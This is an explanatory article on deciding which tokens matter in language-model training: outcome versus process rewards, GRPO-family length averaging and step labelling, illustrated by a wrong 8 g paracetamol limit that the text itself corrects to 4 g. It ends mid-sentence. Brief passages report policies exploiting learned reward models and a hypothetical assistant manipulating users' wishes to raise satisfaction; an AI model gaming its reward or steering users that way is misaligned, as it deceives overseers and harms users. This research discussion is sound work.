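# Deciding which tokens carry the stakes in a language model's output

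## What it means for a token to matter

A large language model is a program that writes text in small units called tokens. A token is roughly a word or part of a word, and a digit or punctuation mark is often its own token. At each step, the model uses the prompt and everything written so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the model emits an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. A chatbot's reply may run to about 500 tokens. Long mathematical reasoning takes far more. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an average of about 23,000 tokens for the model DeepSeek-R1 on problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition.

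Only a few of the tokens in a language model's output would make much difference if they were changed. People who train models, monitor them or check their output all want to find those few, but they often have different ideas of what makes a token important.

In the example used throughout, someone asks a model how much paracetamol an adult may take, and the model writes "no more than 8 g a day". The correct figure is 4 g. *Paracetamol for adults*, from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), gives the maximum in 24 hours as 8 tablets of 500 mg or 4 tablets of 1 g, both of which total 4 g. NHS Wales' poster *Paracetamol Overdose* gives the limit as 4000 mg for an adult of normal weight. Taking more can damage the liver. A single wrong digit doubles the limit in a sentence that is otherwise fine. The slip is easy to imagine because an "8" appears on the official page as a number of tablets.

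### From single tokens to a score for the whole answer

A model first learns by predicting existing text. Given a prompt $x$ and a text of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives to the token that actually came next. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write two stages of training in this form: pretraining on huge collections of text, and supervised fine-tuning on good answers to sample prompts, where the sum runs over the answer's tokens only.

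Every token enters that sum with the same weight. In a training example that reads "no more than 4 g a day", the "4" counts as much as the "a". In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue against equal weighting because common, easy tokens use up most of the learning signal and leave too little for the rare ones on which correct reasoning depends. They propose multiplying each term by a priority, which could be zero or negative. Theirs is a position paper, so it relies on argument and other people's experiments.

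Training of this kind needs a text to copy. Often nobody has one, but people can still tell which of two attempts is better. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) built a training signal out of such choices: a person watched two clips of a program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. OpenAI applied the idea to its InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors produced the data. For each prompt a labeller ranked between four and nine answers, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs. They then trained a reward model $r$, which gives a whole answer one number, so that the numbers predict the choices:

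$$P(y_a \text{ preferred to } y_b) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_a) - r(x, y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and it works like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions.

If a labeller compares the 8 g answer with a 4 g answer and chooses the second, the dataset records the choice but not the digit that decided it. A labeller who did not check the figure might choose the 8 g answer for its friendlier tone, and the dataset would not record that reason either. Even when judging which whole answer was better, OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

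When a program can check the result, as in mathematics or code, developers often replace the learned score with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. With either method, the model typically receives a single number at the end, called the outcome reward, and nothing for the tokens along the way.

### The policy gradient, with and without token weights

Reinforcement learning turns the one number into changes to the model, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. The basic method, REINFORCE, moves the parameters in the direction

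$$g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (R - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_t.$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the policy gave token $y_t$ when generating it, $R$ is the reward, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward of recent answers. Each gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more likely. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the answer if the reward is above the baseline, and pushes them all down if it is below.

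A token weight $w_t$ makes the push uneven:

$$g_w = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,(R - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_t.$$

*ARCA* (2026) shows the two formulas side by side and makes the weights sum to 1. Other papers keep the average weight at 1. The total reward stays the same, and the weights only change how it is divided among the tokens. A trainer who knew that the problem in the paracetamol answer was "8 g" could put most of the weight there and little or none on "a day".

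*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026), for example, computes the weights using the gradients of a reward model, which predict how much the reward would rise if the update made the token at each position more likely. If $d_t$ is this prediction and $A$ is the score of the whole answer relative to its baseline, the weights are $w_t = T \cdot \mathrm{softmax}_t(A d_t/\tau)$, where $\tau$ sets how sharply they concentrate. The weights are always positive, so the update still suppresses a bad answer, but it suppresses tokens with a low $d_t$ more.

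There is also a standard definition of what a token contributed, and it needs two quantities. The value of a partial answer is the reward to expect if the policy continues from there, $V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t]$, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before position $t$. The advantage of a token is how much the value changes when the token arrives:

$$A(s_t, y_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

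This form holds when the reward comes only at the end and is not discounted, as is usual for language models. At the last token, the reward $R$ replaces $V(s_{t+1})$.

For example, suppose a checker gives 1 for the right limit and 0 otherwise. After "no more than", the model writes "4 g" nine times in ten and "8" one time in ten. After "8", it is equally likely to continue with "g", which is wrong, or "tablets of 500 mg", which is right. The value just before the digit is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$. After "8" the value is 0.5, so "8" has an advantage of −0.45. After "8 g" the value is 0, so "g" has an advantage of −0.5. The advantage of "g" is slightly more negative than that of "8", although most human readers would mark "8" as the error.

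In practice nobody knows these values and someone has to estimate them. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second network to predict the value at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons for dropping that network. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it costs a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to make accurate at each token when only the last token receives a score. The replacement is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments), scores each one, and compares each score with the rest of the group:

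$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)} \quad \text{for every token } t \text{ of answer } i.$$

The right-hand side has no $t$, so every token of an answer gets the same advantage. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the same is true of other algorithms without a value network.

If a model gives eight answers to the paracetamol question, six right and two wrong, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. In the wrong answers, "no", "more", "than" and "day" all receive −1.73, just as "8" does. But if all eight answers open with the same words and have about the same length, the six small rewards and two large penalties on those words add up to zero. Only the tokens that differ between right and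 wrong answers are raised or lowered overall. GRPO therefore relies on averaging over many answers to find what the advantage would give directly. More averaging is needed when an answer runs to 23,000 tokens and no two answers share more than their opening. Zhang calls equal credit a crude approximation that still works for shorter texts.

### Four senses of "important"

The advantage is one precise notion of a token's importance. In ordinary use the word covers at least four:

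- the token is itself wrong or harmful;
- the token caused the final result;
- the token is worth training on;
- an error at that token would cost a great deal.

These can pick out different tokens even in one short sentence. Suppose the model had written: "Well, counting in tablets, the limit is 8, so take no more than 8 g a day."

The error here is "8 g". Neither token is wrong alone, since the same "8" is correct a few words earlier, where it counts 500 mg tablets. Someone marking the error has to decide whether to mark the digit, the digit with its unit, or the whole instruction.

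An earlier word may have caused the mistake. If the model had begun with "In grams", it might well have given the right answer, 4. If so, the word "tablets" contributed a lot to the mistake, although it is true and harmless in itself. To test this, someone would have to replace the word, sample many continuations and count how often the answer is right.

The result of such a test also depends on the replacement. A model that has firmly learned the wrong figure might write "8" before "g" 97 times in 100. The answer is then almost sure to fail before the digit is written. The value at that point is only 0.03, so the advantage of "8" is −0.03. Replacing the "8" with a "4" by hand, though, changes the answer from wrong to right. Both measurements are sound, and they differ by a factor of more than thirty because one compares "8" with what the model would usually write and the other compares it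 with the correct digit. Zhang therefore asks researchers to state the alternative before they discuss a token's causal credit. Credit from a learned value network measures the effect of a replacement even less directly. *VETTA* (2026), a method for training models that act over several turns, spreads credit over tokens according to differences between value estimates, with the explicit caveat that this does not identify the effect of replacing a token.

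The tokens worth training on are different again. When a model already gives the correct "4" a probability close to 1, the gradient at that token is close to zero, so one more example barely changes the model, however dangerous a mistake there would be. For the model that writes "8" 97 times in 100, the most useful token to reinforce is the "4" in one of its three correct answers, even though that token contains no error.

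A token's stakes depend on how much harm an error there could do, whether or not the model got it right. If an answer gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, the "4" in a correct "4 g" has the same stakes as the "8" in a wrong "8 g". A reviewer looking for high-stakes tokens would therefore check the "4", even though a reviewer looking only for errors would skip it. The stakes also depend on the reader. A student who copies "8 g" into an exam loses a mark, but a patient who takes that much may damage their liver. OpenAI at first asked InstructGPT's labellers to judge whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text. Some harmful errors are omissions, so there is no token to mark. For example, an answer might leave out the NHS warning that people who weigh less than 50 kg may need a lower dose.

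The model's uncertainty doesn't reliably match any of the four. The model might have started its answer with "Well", "Adults", "The" or "It" with about equal probability, so the first word is the most uncertain point in the sentence, but the choice has no consequences. The model chose the digit with 97% confidence, so anyone who looks only for uncertainty will flag "Well" and miss "8".

### Where the judgement is used

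The judgement has three main uses, each with different requirements. In training, it supplies the weights $w_t$. It must cover every token of a very large number of answers, so keeping the compute per token low is important, and the policy will change in response to whatever the weights reward. In live monitoring, a second system reads the text as the model produces it and can stop the model or raise an alarm, so it has to judge "8" before the rest of the sentence is available. In human review, the judgement directs a reader's attention. A pharmacist checking a page of drug advice has time for only a few highlighted spans, so highlighting too many is almost as unhelpful as highlighting none.

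There are five competing views on how to decide which tokens matter. One is to score only the whole answer, without trying to judge individual tokens, and rely on averages over many answers to separate the tokens that matter from the rest. Another is to have people mark the steps and spans that count, often to train a process reward model, which then scores each step of new answers. Some researchers hold that importance is a causal effect, which they measure by changing a token and sampling what follows. Others hope to infer importance from signals the model already produces, such as the entropy of its next-token probabilities, with almost no extra computation. The last view judges the stakes of a passage by the harm it could do to someone who relied on it, however confident the model was.

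## The view that only the whole answer should be scored

There is a strong case for scoring only the whole answer. Trainers want a better final result, and an outcome reward measures it directly. Any finer score adds someone's guess about which parts of the answer deserve credit. Averaged over enough answers, the plain REINFORCE update also points in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Weighting tokens unevenly removes that guarantee.

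Scoring parts of an output separately can also punish useful behaviour. Suppose a model reasoning about paracetamol first writes "8 g", then notices that the 8 refers to 500 mg tablets, and ends with 4 g. Someone marking errors would penalise the first figure. An outcome reward would not, because the model corrected the mistake before giving its final answer.

### DeepSeek's experience

The best-known evidence is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how DeepSeek's R1-Zero model learned to reason from outcome rewards alone. For each question, the model produced 16 answers, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later. It earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags, but not for the reasoning itself. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its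 answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although nobody had rewarded those habits directly.

DeepSeek's result shows that outcome rewards can be enough, but not that step scores would have done worse, because DeepSeek reports no matching run with them. The result also depended on a capable starting model, since models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed to improve meaningfully on the same kind of problem in early experiments. It also depended on a reliable checker, and DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct.

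DeepSeek tried process reward models and explains in an appendix on unsuccessful attempts why it gave them up. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether a step is right because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. A policy trained against a learned scorer also ends up exploiting it, and retraining the scorer takes more computation and complicates the rest of training. DeepSeek found process reward models good at picking the best of several finished answers and at guiding a search, but judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training. It gives no figures for this, and adds that its failures don't prove the approach can't work.

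The complaint about exploitation applies to learned scorers of any kind, whether they score steps or whole answers. DeepSeek also refused to use learned reward models for whole answers in reasoning tasks, for the same reason. When training the final R1 model, it did use them for general questions, but only in the last 400 of one stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. The complaint is therefore a reason to prefer programs that check answers. Only the objections about defining and judging steps count specifically against process supervision.

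A smaller experiment in the same paper bears more directly on token credit. In PPO, the setting $\lambda$ controls how far a token's advantage relies on the value network's estimates at later tokens. The advantage of token $t$ includes the final reward multiplied by $\lambda^{T-t}$, where $T$ is the position of the last token. At the common setting of 0.95, a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6% of the final reward directly, and the rest of its credit depends on the network. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the actual reward minus the value predicted at that token. On a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at 0.95 and nearly matched it at 1. DeepSeek presents this as a tuning problem. The result also suggests that token credit from a poor estimator can be worse than no token credit, although the test covered only one model and one task. DeepSeek's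 explanation is that reasoning models revise their work as they go, so half an answer is a poor guide to how the whole will turn out.

### What a learner loses by seeing only totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study the question mathematically. In their model an answer has $H$ steps. At step $h$ the policy is in a state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$ and earns a true reward $r^\star(s_h, a_h)$. Process supervision reveals every one of these rewards. Outcome supervision reveals only their sum $R$. The learner can still try to recover the separate rewards by choosing, from a class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, the one whose sums best fit the recorded totals:

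$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R \Big)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is one recorded run. Whether $\hat r$ is any good for judging a new policy $\pi$ depends on how well the data cover what $\pi$ does. If $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$, and $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the policy that produced the data, the coverage coefficient is

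$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h} \sup_{s_h,\, a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s_h,a)}.$$

A value of 10 means that $\pi$ does nothing more than ten times as often as the data policy did. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected total for $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the expected total according to $\hat r$. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

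$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for $n$ recorded runs. It assumes that the runs are independent and come from one fixed policy, that the total reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the true reward function is in $\mathcal{R}$. For the bound to be useful, $C_{\text{sa}}$ must also be reasonably small. The learner can then fill in the missing step rewards with $\hat r$ and run any algorithm designed for process supervision. The usual guarantees for those algorithms already contain $C_{\text{sa}}$, so working from totals costs at most an extra power of $H$.

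The surprising part is that errors don't hide by cancelling. $\hat r$ might be too high by 0.3 at one step and too low by 0.3 at another. Every total in the data would fit, but a policy that took only one of those steps would get the wrong score. The proof rules this out using states that many runs share. In the model, what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the run got there, so the data mix different ways in with different ways out. If $f$ is the error in $\hat r$, added up over steps, then

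$$\mathrm{Var}(f(\tau) \mid s_h) = \mathrm{Var}(f_{\text{before}} \mid s_h) + \mathrm{Var}(f_{\text{after}} \mid s_h).$$

When the total error is small, both parts must be nearly constant at any state that appears often in the data. States where this fails are rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often. Applying this argument at each of the $H$ steps bounds the error over the whole run.

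A language model has no shared states of this kind if each token counts as a step, because the state is the entire text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing training on preferences, that $C_{\text{sa}}$ then becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole answers. This ratio can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. If the new policy makes every token of some answer just 1% more likely than the old one did, the ratio is $1.01^T$, which is about 145 for 500 tokens and about $10^{99}$ for 23,000. The comparison with process supervision still holds, because the standard guarantees for process supervision contain the same coefficient, but neither guarantee is useful when the coefficient is that large. The theorem refutes the general belief that learning from outcomes must be exponentially harder, but it doesn't show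 that outcomes are an efficient way to train on long texts.

Polynomial factors can also be large. To keep the bound fixed as $H$ grows, $n$ must grow as $H^3$. Going from 500 tokens to 23,000 therefore multiplies $n$ by about 97,000, even if coverage stays equally good. If each step is a paragraph instead of a token, $H$ might be only 50. These are worst-case upper bounds, so real training may need far less data, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether the factor can be reduced.

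The theorem also uses "step reward" narrowly, to mean one of the amounts that add up to the total reward. If a checker scores only the final answer, all the earlier rewards are zero, and recording them would add no information. A person who marks a step as sound is instead judging whether the answer is still on course.

Their second result deals with this other kind of score. Take any policy $\mu$, even a weak one, and reward each step with its advantage under $\mu$. The best policy for the new rewards is also the best for the original outcome reward. For text, the reason is that the advantages add up to the outcome minus a constant:

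$$\sum_{t} A^{\mu}(s_t, y_t) = R - V^{\mu}(s_1).$$

In the paracetamol example, "8" had an advantage of −0.45 and "g" had one of −0.5. They sum to −0.95, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.95. Rewarding each step with the expected final reward after it, instead of the change in that expectation, breaks this equality because the sum counts the same expected success many times. Jia and colleagues construct a case where the policy that maximises this sum falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the reward scale.

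Outcome supervision therefore implicitly gives a valid score for every token, without people having to mark steps. Extracting that score is harder, because it requires estimating the advantages, usually by sampling continuations from many points, and errors in those estimates weaken the guarantee in proportion to $H$. The result supports measuring each token's effect at least as much as it supports leaving tokens unscored.

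The equivalence has limits even in theory. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to a learner that gathers its own data. With good coverage, outcomes are again nearly as informative as step rewards. But the paper also constructs two-step problems where outcomes are much less informative. A learner that sees both rewards needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the reward function, while a learner that sees only their sum needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with $d$. The gap arises because the sum hides a pattern that the separate rewards would reveal, not because of the problems' length.

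### Noise grows with length

The main practical objection to a shared score is noise. Write $z_t$ for the gradient term $\nabla_\theta \log p_t$ of token $t$, looking at one parameter for simplicity. Before the policy draws the token, the expected value of $z_t$ is zero. Now suppose the reward depends on a single token $k$. For every other token, $(R-b)\,z_t$ averages to zero, so it teaches the policy nothing, but it still varies from answer to answer. If each $z_t$ has variance $\sigma^2$ independently of the reward, these idle terms add a variance of

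$$(T-1)\,\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2]$$

to the update. The useful term from token $k$ stays the same size. To keep the same ratio of signal to noise, the number of sampled answers must grow in proportion to $T$, so an answer of 23,000 tokens needs 46 times as many samples as one of 500. This overstates the problem somewhat. Tokens of which the policy was almost certain add little noise, so what counts is the number of places where it had a real choice.

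The problem is much worse for agents, which work over many turns with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Zhang puts their runs at 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more, and cites one software-engineering setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the agent makes one bad tool call on turn 3 and the task fails, dozens of correct actions afterwards receive the same penalty. More sampling would average this out, but it would take a lot of compute. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers in each round of R1-Zero's training, and the same number of 131,000-token runs would come to about a billion tokens per round.

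In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) agree that one shared score often gives high-variance gradients on long outputs, but they argue that when the score comes from noisy judgements of whole answers, splitting it too finely can amplify the noise. They divide the score among sentences first and then, within limits, among the tokens of each sentence. Defenders of outcome rewards can add that more samples reduce the noise in a shared score but don't correct a systematic mistake in the token weights. The case for outcome rewards is strongest when sampling takes little compute and checking is reliable, and it weakens as each attempt gets longer and takes more compute.

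### "Uniform" is also a choice

Even a trainer who gives every token in an answer the same advantage has to decide how much a token in a short answer counts compared with one in a long answer. GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers. DAPO, a 2025 variant, averages over all tokens in the group at once. Dr. GRPO, another variant from 2025, divides by a constant that doesn't depend on length. If $\ell_{i,t}$ is the contribution of token $t$ in answer $i$, $T_i$ is that answer's length and $G$ is the number of answers, the three objectives are

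$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}, \qquad \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}.$$

In the earlier example of eight paracetamol answers, each of the six right ones has an advantage of +0.58 and each of the two wrong ones has −1.73. Suppose the right answers have 1,000 tokens each and the wrong ones 4,000. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, but that scales both advantages equally, so their ratio doesn't change.

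| Rule | Push on a token in a wrong answer, relative to one in a right answer | Total push from all wrong answers, relative to all right ones |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.75 times | equal |
| DAPO | 3 times | 4 times |
| Dr. GRPO | 3 times | 4 times |

Under GRPO's rule, a wrong "8" in a ten-token answer receives 100 times the push of a wrong "8" in a 1,000-token answer with the same advantage, although both could hurt the same patient. The rule also favours long answers when they are wrong and short answers when they are right. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that long wrong answers get a smaller penalty per token than short wrong ones. By the same arithmetic, short right answers get a larger reward per token than long right ones. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a small model trained with GRPO's averaging tended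 to write longer answers when it was wrong. That fits the argument, although hard questions also tend to produce long, wrong answers.

The direction of the harm depends on the task. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in crowded images, where a longer output means more objects found. Early in training, short lists were more likely to earn a positive advantage, and GRPO's averaging gave their tokens extra weight, so the policy drifted towards listing fewer objects. The model's developers argue for Dr. GRPO's fixed constant instead, though according to *A First-Principles Derivation*, that constant makes the gradient noisier.

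Counting all tokens equally introduces a different bias, as the last column of the table shows. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show that under DAPO's rule the balance between encouraging right answers and discouraging wrong ones shifts with their average lengths. They propose averaging over tokens separately within the right and the wrong answers, then weighting the two averages by the number of answers in each group. They compared this with GRPO's and DAPO's rules on two small models and two sets of mathematics problems. DAPO's rule reached a higher peak accuracy than GRPO's in three of the four combinations, but GRPO's had the higher final accuracy in three. The balanced rule had the best final accuracy in three combinations and the best peak in two, so the improvement was less consistent than the paper claims. Most of the differences were under two percentage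 points.

Practitioners in 2026 haven't agreed on how to average. Huang and colleagues report that averaging over all tokens is the default in verl, a widely used training library. But *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, recommends that if answers get longer while accuracy stays flat, practitioners switch to averaging within each answer before averaging across answers. It also advises checking what the training software does, since the published equation may not show it. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, has no division by length.

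Length also matters when the answers come from an older version of the policy. Trainers then weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. GSPO, another relative of GRPO, keeps this ratio stable by taking its $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that a short and a long answer can then get the same weight even though their true ratios differ exponentially. If each token has become about 1% more likely, the true ratio is about 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000, but GSPO gives both answers a weight of 1.01.

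A method that weights tokens may beat "uniform" credit under one averaging rule only because it corrects that rule's length bias. A fair test therefore needs several uniform baselines, and ideally a comparison with random weights as well.

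## The view that people should mark the steps and spans that count

Supporters of human marking want to train models on the specific mistakes that people point out. If a model's answer gives a wrong dose limit, such as "no more than 8 g a day", a pharmacist can immediately point to the error, while an outcome reward records only that the answer was bad.

Part of their case is that people judge the parts of an answer more reliably than the whole. A long answer may combine a wrong figure, a useful warning and a paragraph of padding, and anyone comparing two such answers has to decide how much each part counts, which someone marking errors can avoid. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked the same workers for both kinds of judgement. The workers agreed more often about each type of error than about which answer was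 better, although they seldom marked exactly the same words. Specific judgements were also easier for a model to learn. A reward model that compared answers only for missing information was right 70.9% of the time, against 57.2% for one trained on overall preferences. The comparison may favour the first model, because an automatic rule derived its labels from the workers' corrections, and such labels are probably more consistent than people's choices.

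The rest of the case is about safety. Suppose a model writes that the limit is eight 1 g tablets, which makes 4 g. It earns the full outcome reward because 4 g is correct, but a patient who counts tablets will take twice the limit. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example of a correct answer reached through a wrong step. A model was asked how many face masks someone who uses six a day would use in two days. It multiplied by two because "there are 2 days in a day", and got the correct answer, 12.

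Uesato and colleagues also worry about systems that influence their own feedback. An assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction could learn to steer them towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its merits, a later change in their wishes doesn't raise the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant could still influence them, but training would not encourage it to. Their mathematics experiments couldn't test this theoretical argument. They also caution that the steps a model writes down may not match the computation inside it.

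### How process supervision works

Process supervision trains a model on judgements of each step of an answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to competition mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They first trained a version of GPT-4 to put each step of a solution on a new line, so that line breaks marked where each step ended.

People then read each solution from the top. They knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution to compare it with. They labelled a step positive if it was correct and reasonable and made progress, negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, and neutral if it was valid but unhelpful or slightly misleading.

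Lightman and colleagues had labellers stop at the first negative step, partly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. For a correct solution, both methods give the same information, namely that every step is right. For a wrong one, both reveal that there is a mistake, and the step labels add only its location. The rule also limits the work, since someone without an answer key has to find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong. It also avoids the awkward question of whether a step is correct if it follows logically from a wrong number.

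The labels train a process reward model, a language model that reads the problem and the solution so far and predicts the label at the end of each step. If $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the labelled steps and $\ell_k$ is the label of step $k$, training lowers

$$L(\phi) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log q_\phi(\ell_k \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_k),$$

where $q_\phi$ is the probability that the scorer gives to the label the person chose. To score a whole solution of $n$ steps, the researchers multiplied the probabilities that each step was acceptable:

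$$S = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p_k.$$

Suppose a solution states that a tablet contains 500 mg ($p = 0.99$), that the limit is 8 tablets (0.98) and that this makes 8 g (0.05). Its score is the product of these probabilities, about 0.05. If the last step were "4 g", at 0.97, the score would be 0.94. The product penalises length, since ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82 and forty give 0.45. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this, but it made little difference in their tests, solving 77.6% of problems compared with 78.2% for the product.

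Labels are expensive, so the researchers mostly showed people solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that the current scorer rated highly. Each of these was certain to expose a mistake by the scorer. In a simulation with smaller models, choosing solutions this way made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

### The early comparisons with outcome supervision

Uesato's team at DeepMind had made the comparison a year earlier on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, and the researchers counted every step before it as correct and the rest as incorrect. This gave them 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. For the results in the table below, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a trained scorer chose one.

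| How the model learned | How one solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for the final answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copying human solutions | Scorer trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Copying human solutions | Scorer trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
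| Reward for the final answer | Scorer trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |

Rewarding final answers produced nearly as many correct answers as copying human solutions, and it needed at most four tokens of human-written text per problem instead of hundreds. However, more of those correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. The third and fourth rows test step labels directly, and the labels helped by less than one percentage point on either measure. The reasoning-error rates are too noisy to show which of the two scorers did better. Depending on whether one or both raters had to object for an error to count, the rate ranged from 0.6% to 8.3% for one scorer and from 0.5% to 6.5% for the other.

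One reason for the small gap is that the scorer trained on final answers had learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that spotting a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Using such a scorer as the reward, instead of checking the answer directly, cut faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5% without any step labels. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where wrong steps more often lead to results people like.

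Lightman and colleagues had far more data, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They tested their step scorer by having it pick one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 unseen problems, but didn't train a policy against it. Its picks had the right answer 78.2% of the time. It beat a scorer trained on final answers, and the gap widened as the number of candidates grew. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, the step scorer's picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer scorer and 61.3% for a majority vote.

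However, the two scorers had learned from different solutions. The answer scorer had about ten times as many, drawn at random, while the step scorer's were mostly wrong solutions chosen because they were convincing. For a fairer test, the researchers trained small scorers on identical solutions, using labels from the large step scorer instead of people. The scorers trained on step labels did better at every amount of data.

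Lightman and colleagues were unsure which baseline to compare step labels with. Checking the final answer is the purest form of outcome supervision, but it accepts lucky solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and these may be unusually common in their problem set. The alternative was to use the large scorer to check whether the whole solution was sound. That removes most of the luck, but the results come from a model trained on step labels. Lightman and colleagues preferred this second baseline but left the choice to readers. It did better than answer checking and worse than step labels, so part of the advantage of step labels over answer checking came from catching lucky solutions and part from locating the error.

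They attribute the disagreement with Uesato's results to scale. In their data, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better only when there were many of them.

### Where human step labels stand now

These experiments used models from 2022 and 2023, and reasoning models have since made step labels harder to collect and less necessary. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, was trained without them. Lightman's team had tested step scorers only for choosing among finished answers, and DeepSeek still found them good for that.

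Length is one obstacle. Lightman's dataset has about 11 labels per solution, but a 23,000-token answer with 50 tokens to a step would have 460 steps to check. Stopping at the first error also works poorly for models that correct themselves, because the annotator never reaches the correction. The wrong step's low score then lowers the score for the whole answer, which is the product of the step scores. Under a better rule, the annotator would check whether the mistake survives to the end, but that requires reading the whole answer.

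Some developers now label mathematical steps automatically by sampling continuations from each one. Human marks are more useful where no program can check the answer, as with medical advice or document summaries.

### Separate scores for separate kinds of error

Wu and colleagues designed a scheme for text of that kind. Their workers read a question, some Wikipedia passages and a model's answer, and marked three types of error. Each type had its own unit of text and its own reward model.

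| Type of error | Unit | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 if clean, −1 if not |
| False, or not supported by the passages | Sentence | +1 if clean, −1 if not |
| Missing information | Whole answer | A number learned from comparisons of answers |

Each reward goes to the last token of its unit. If $T_j^k$ is the position where unit $j$ ends for error type $k$, the reward at token $t$ is

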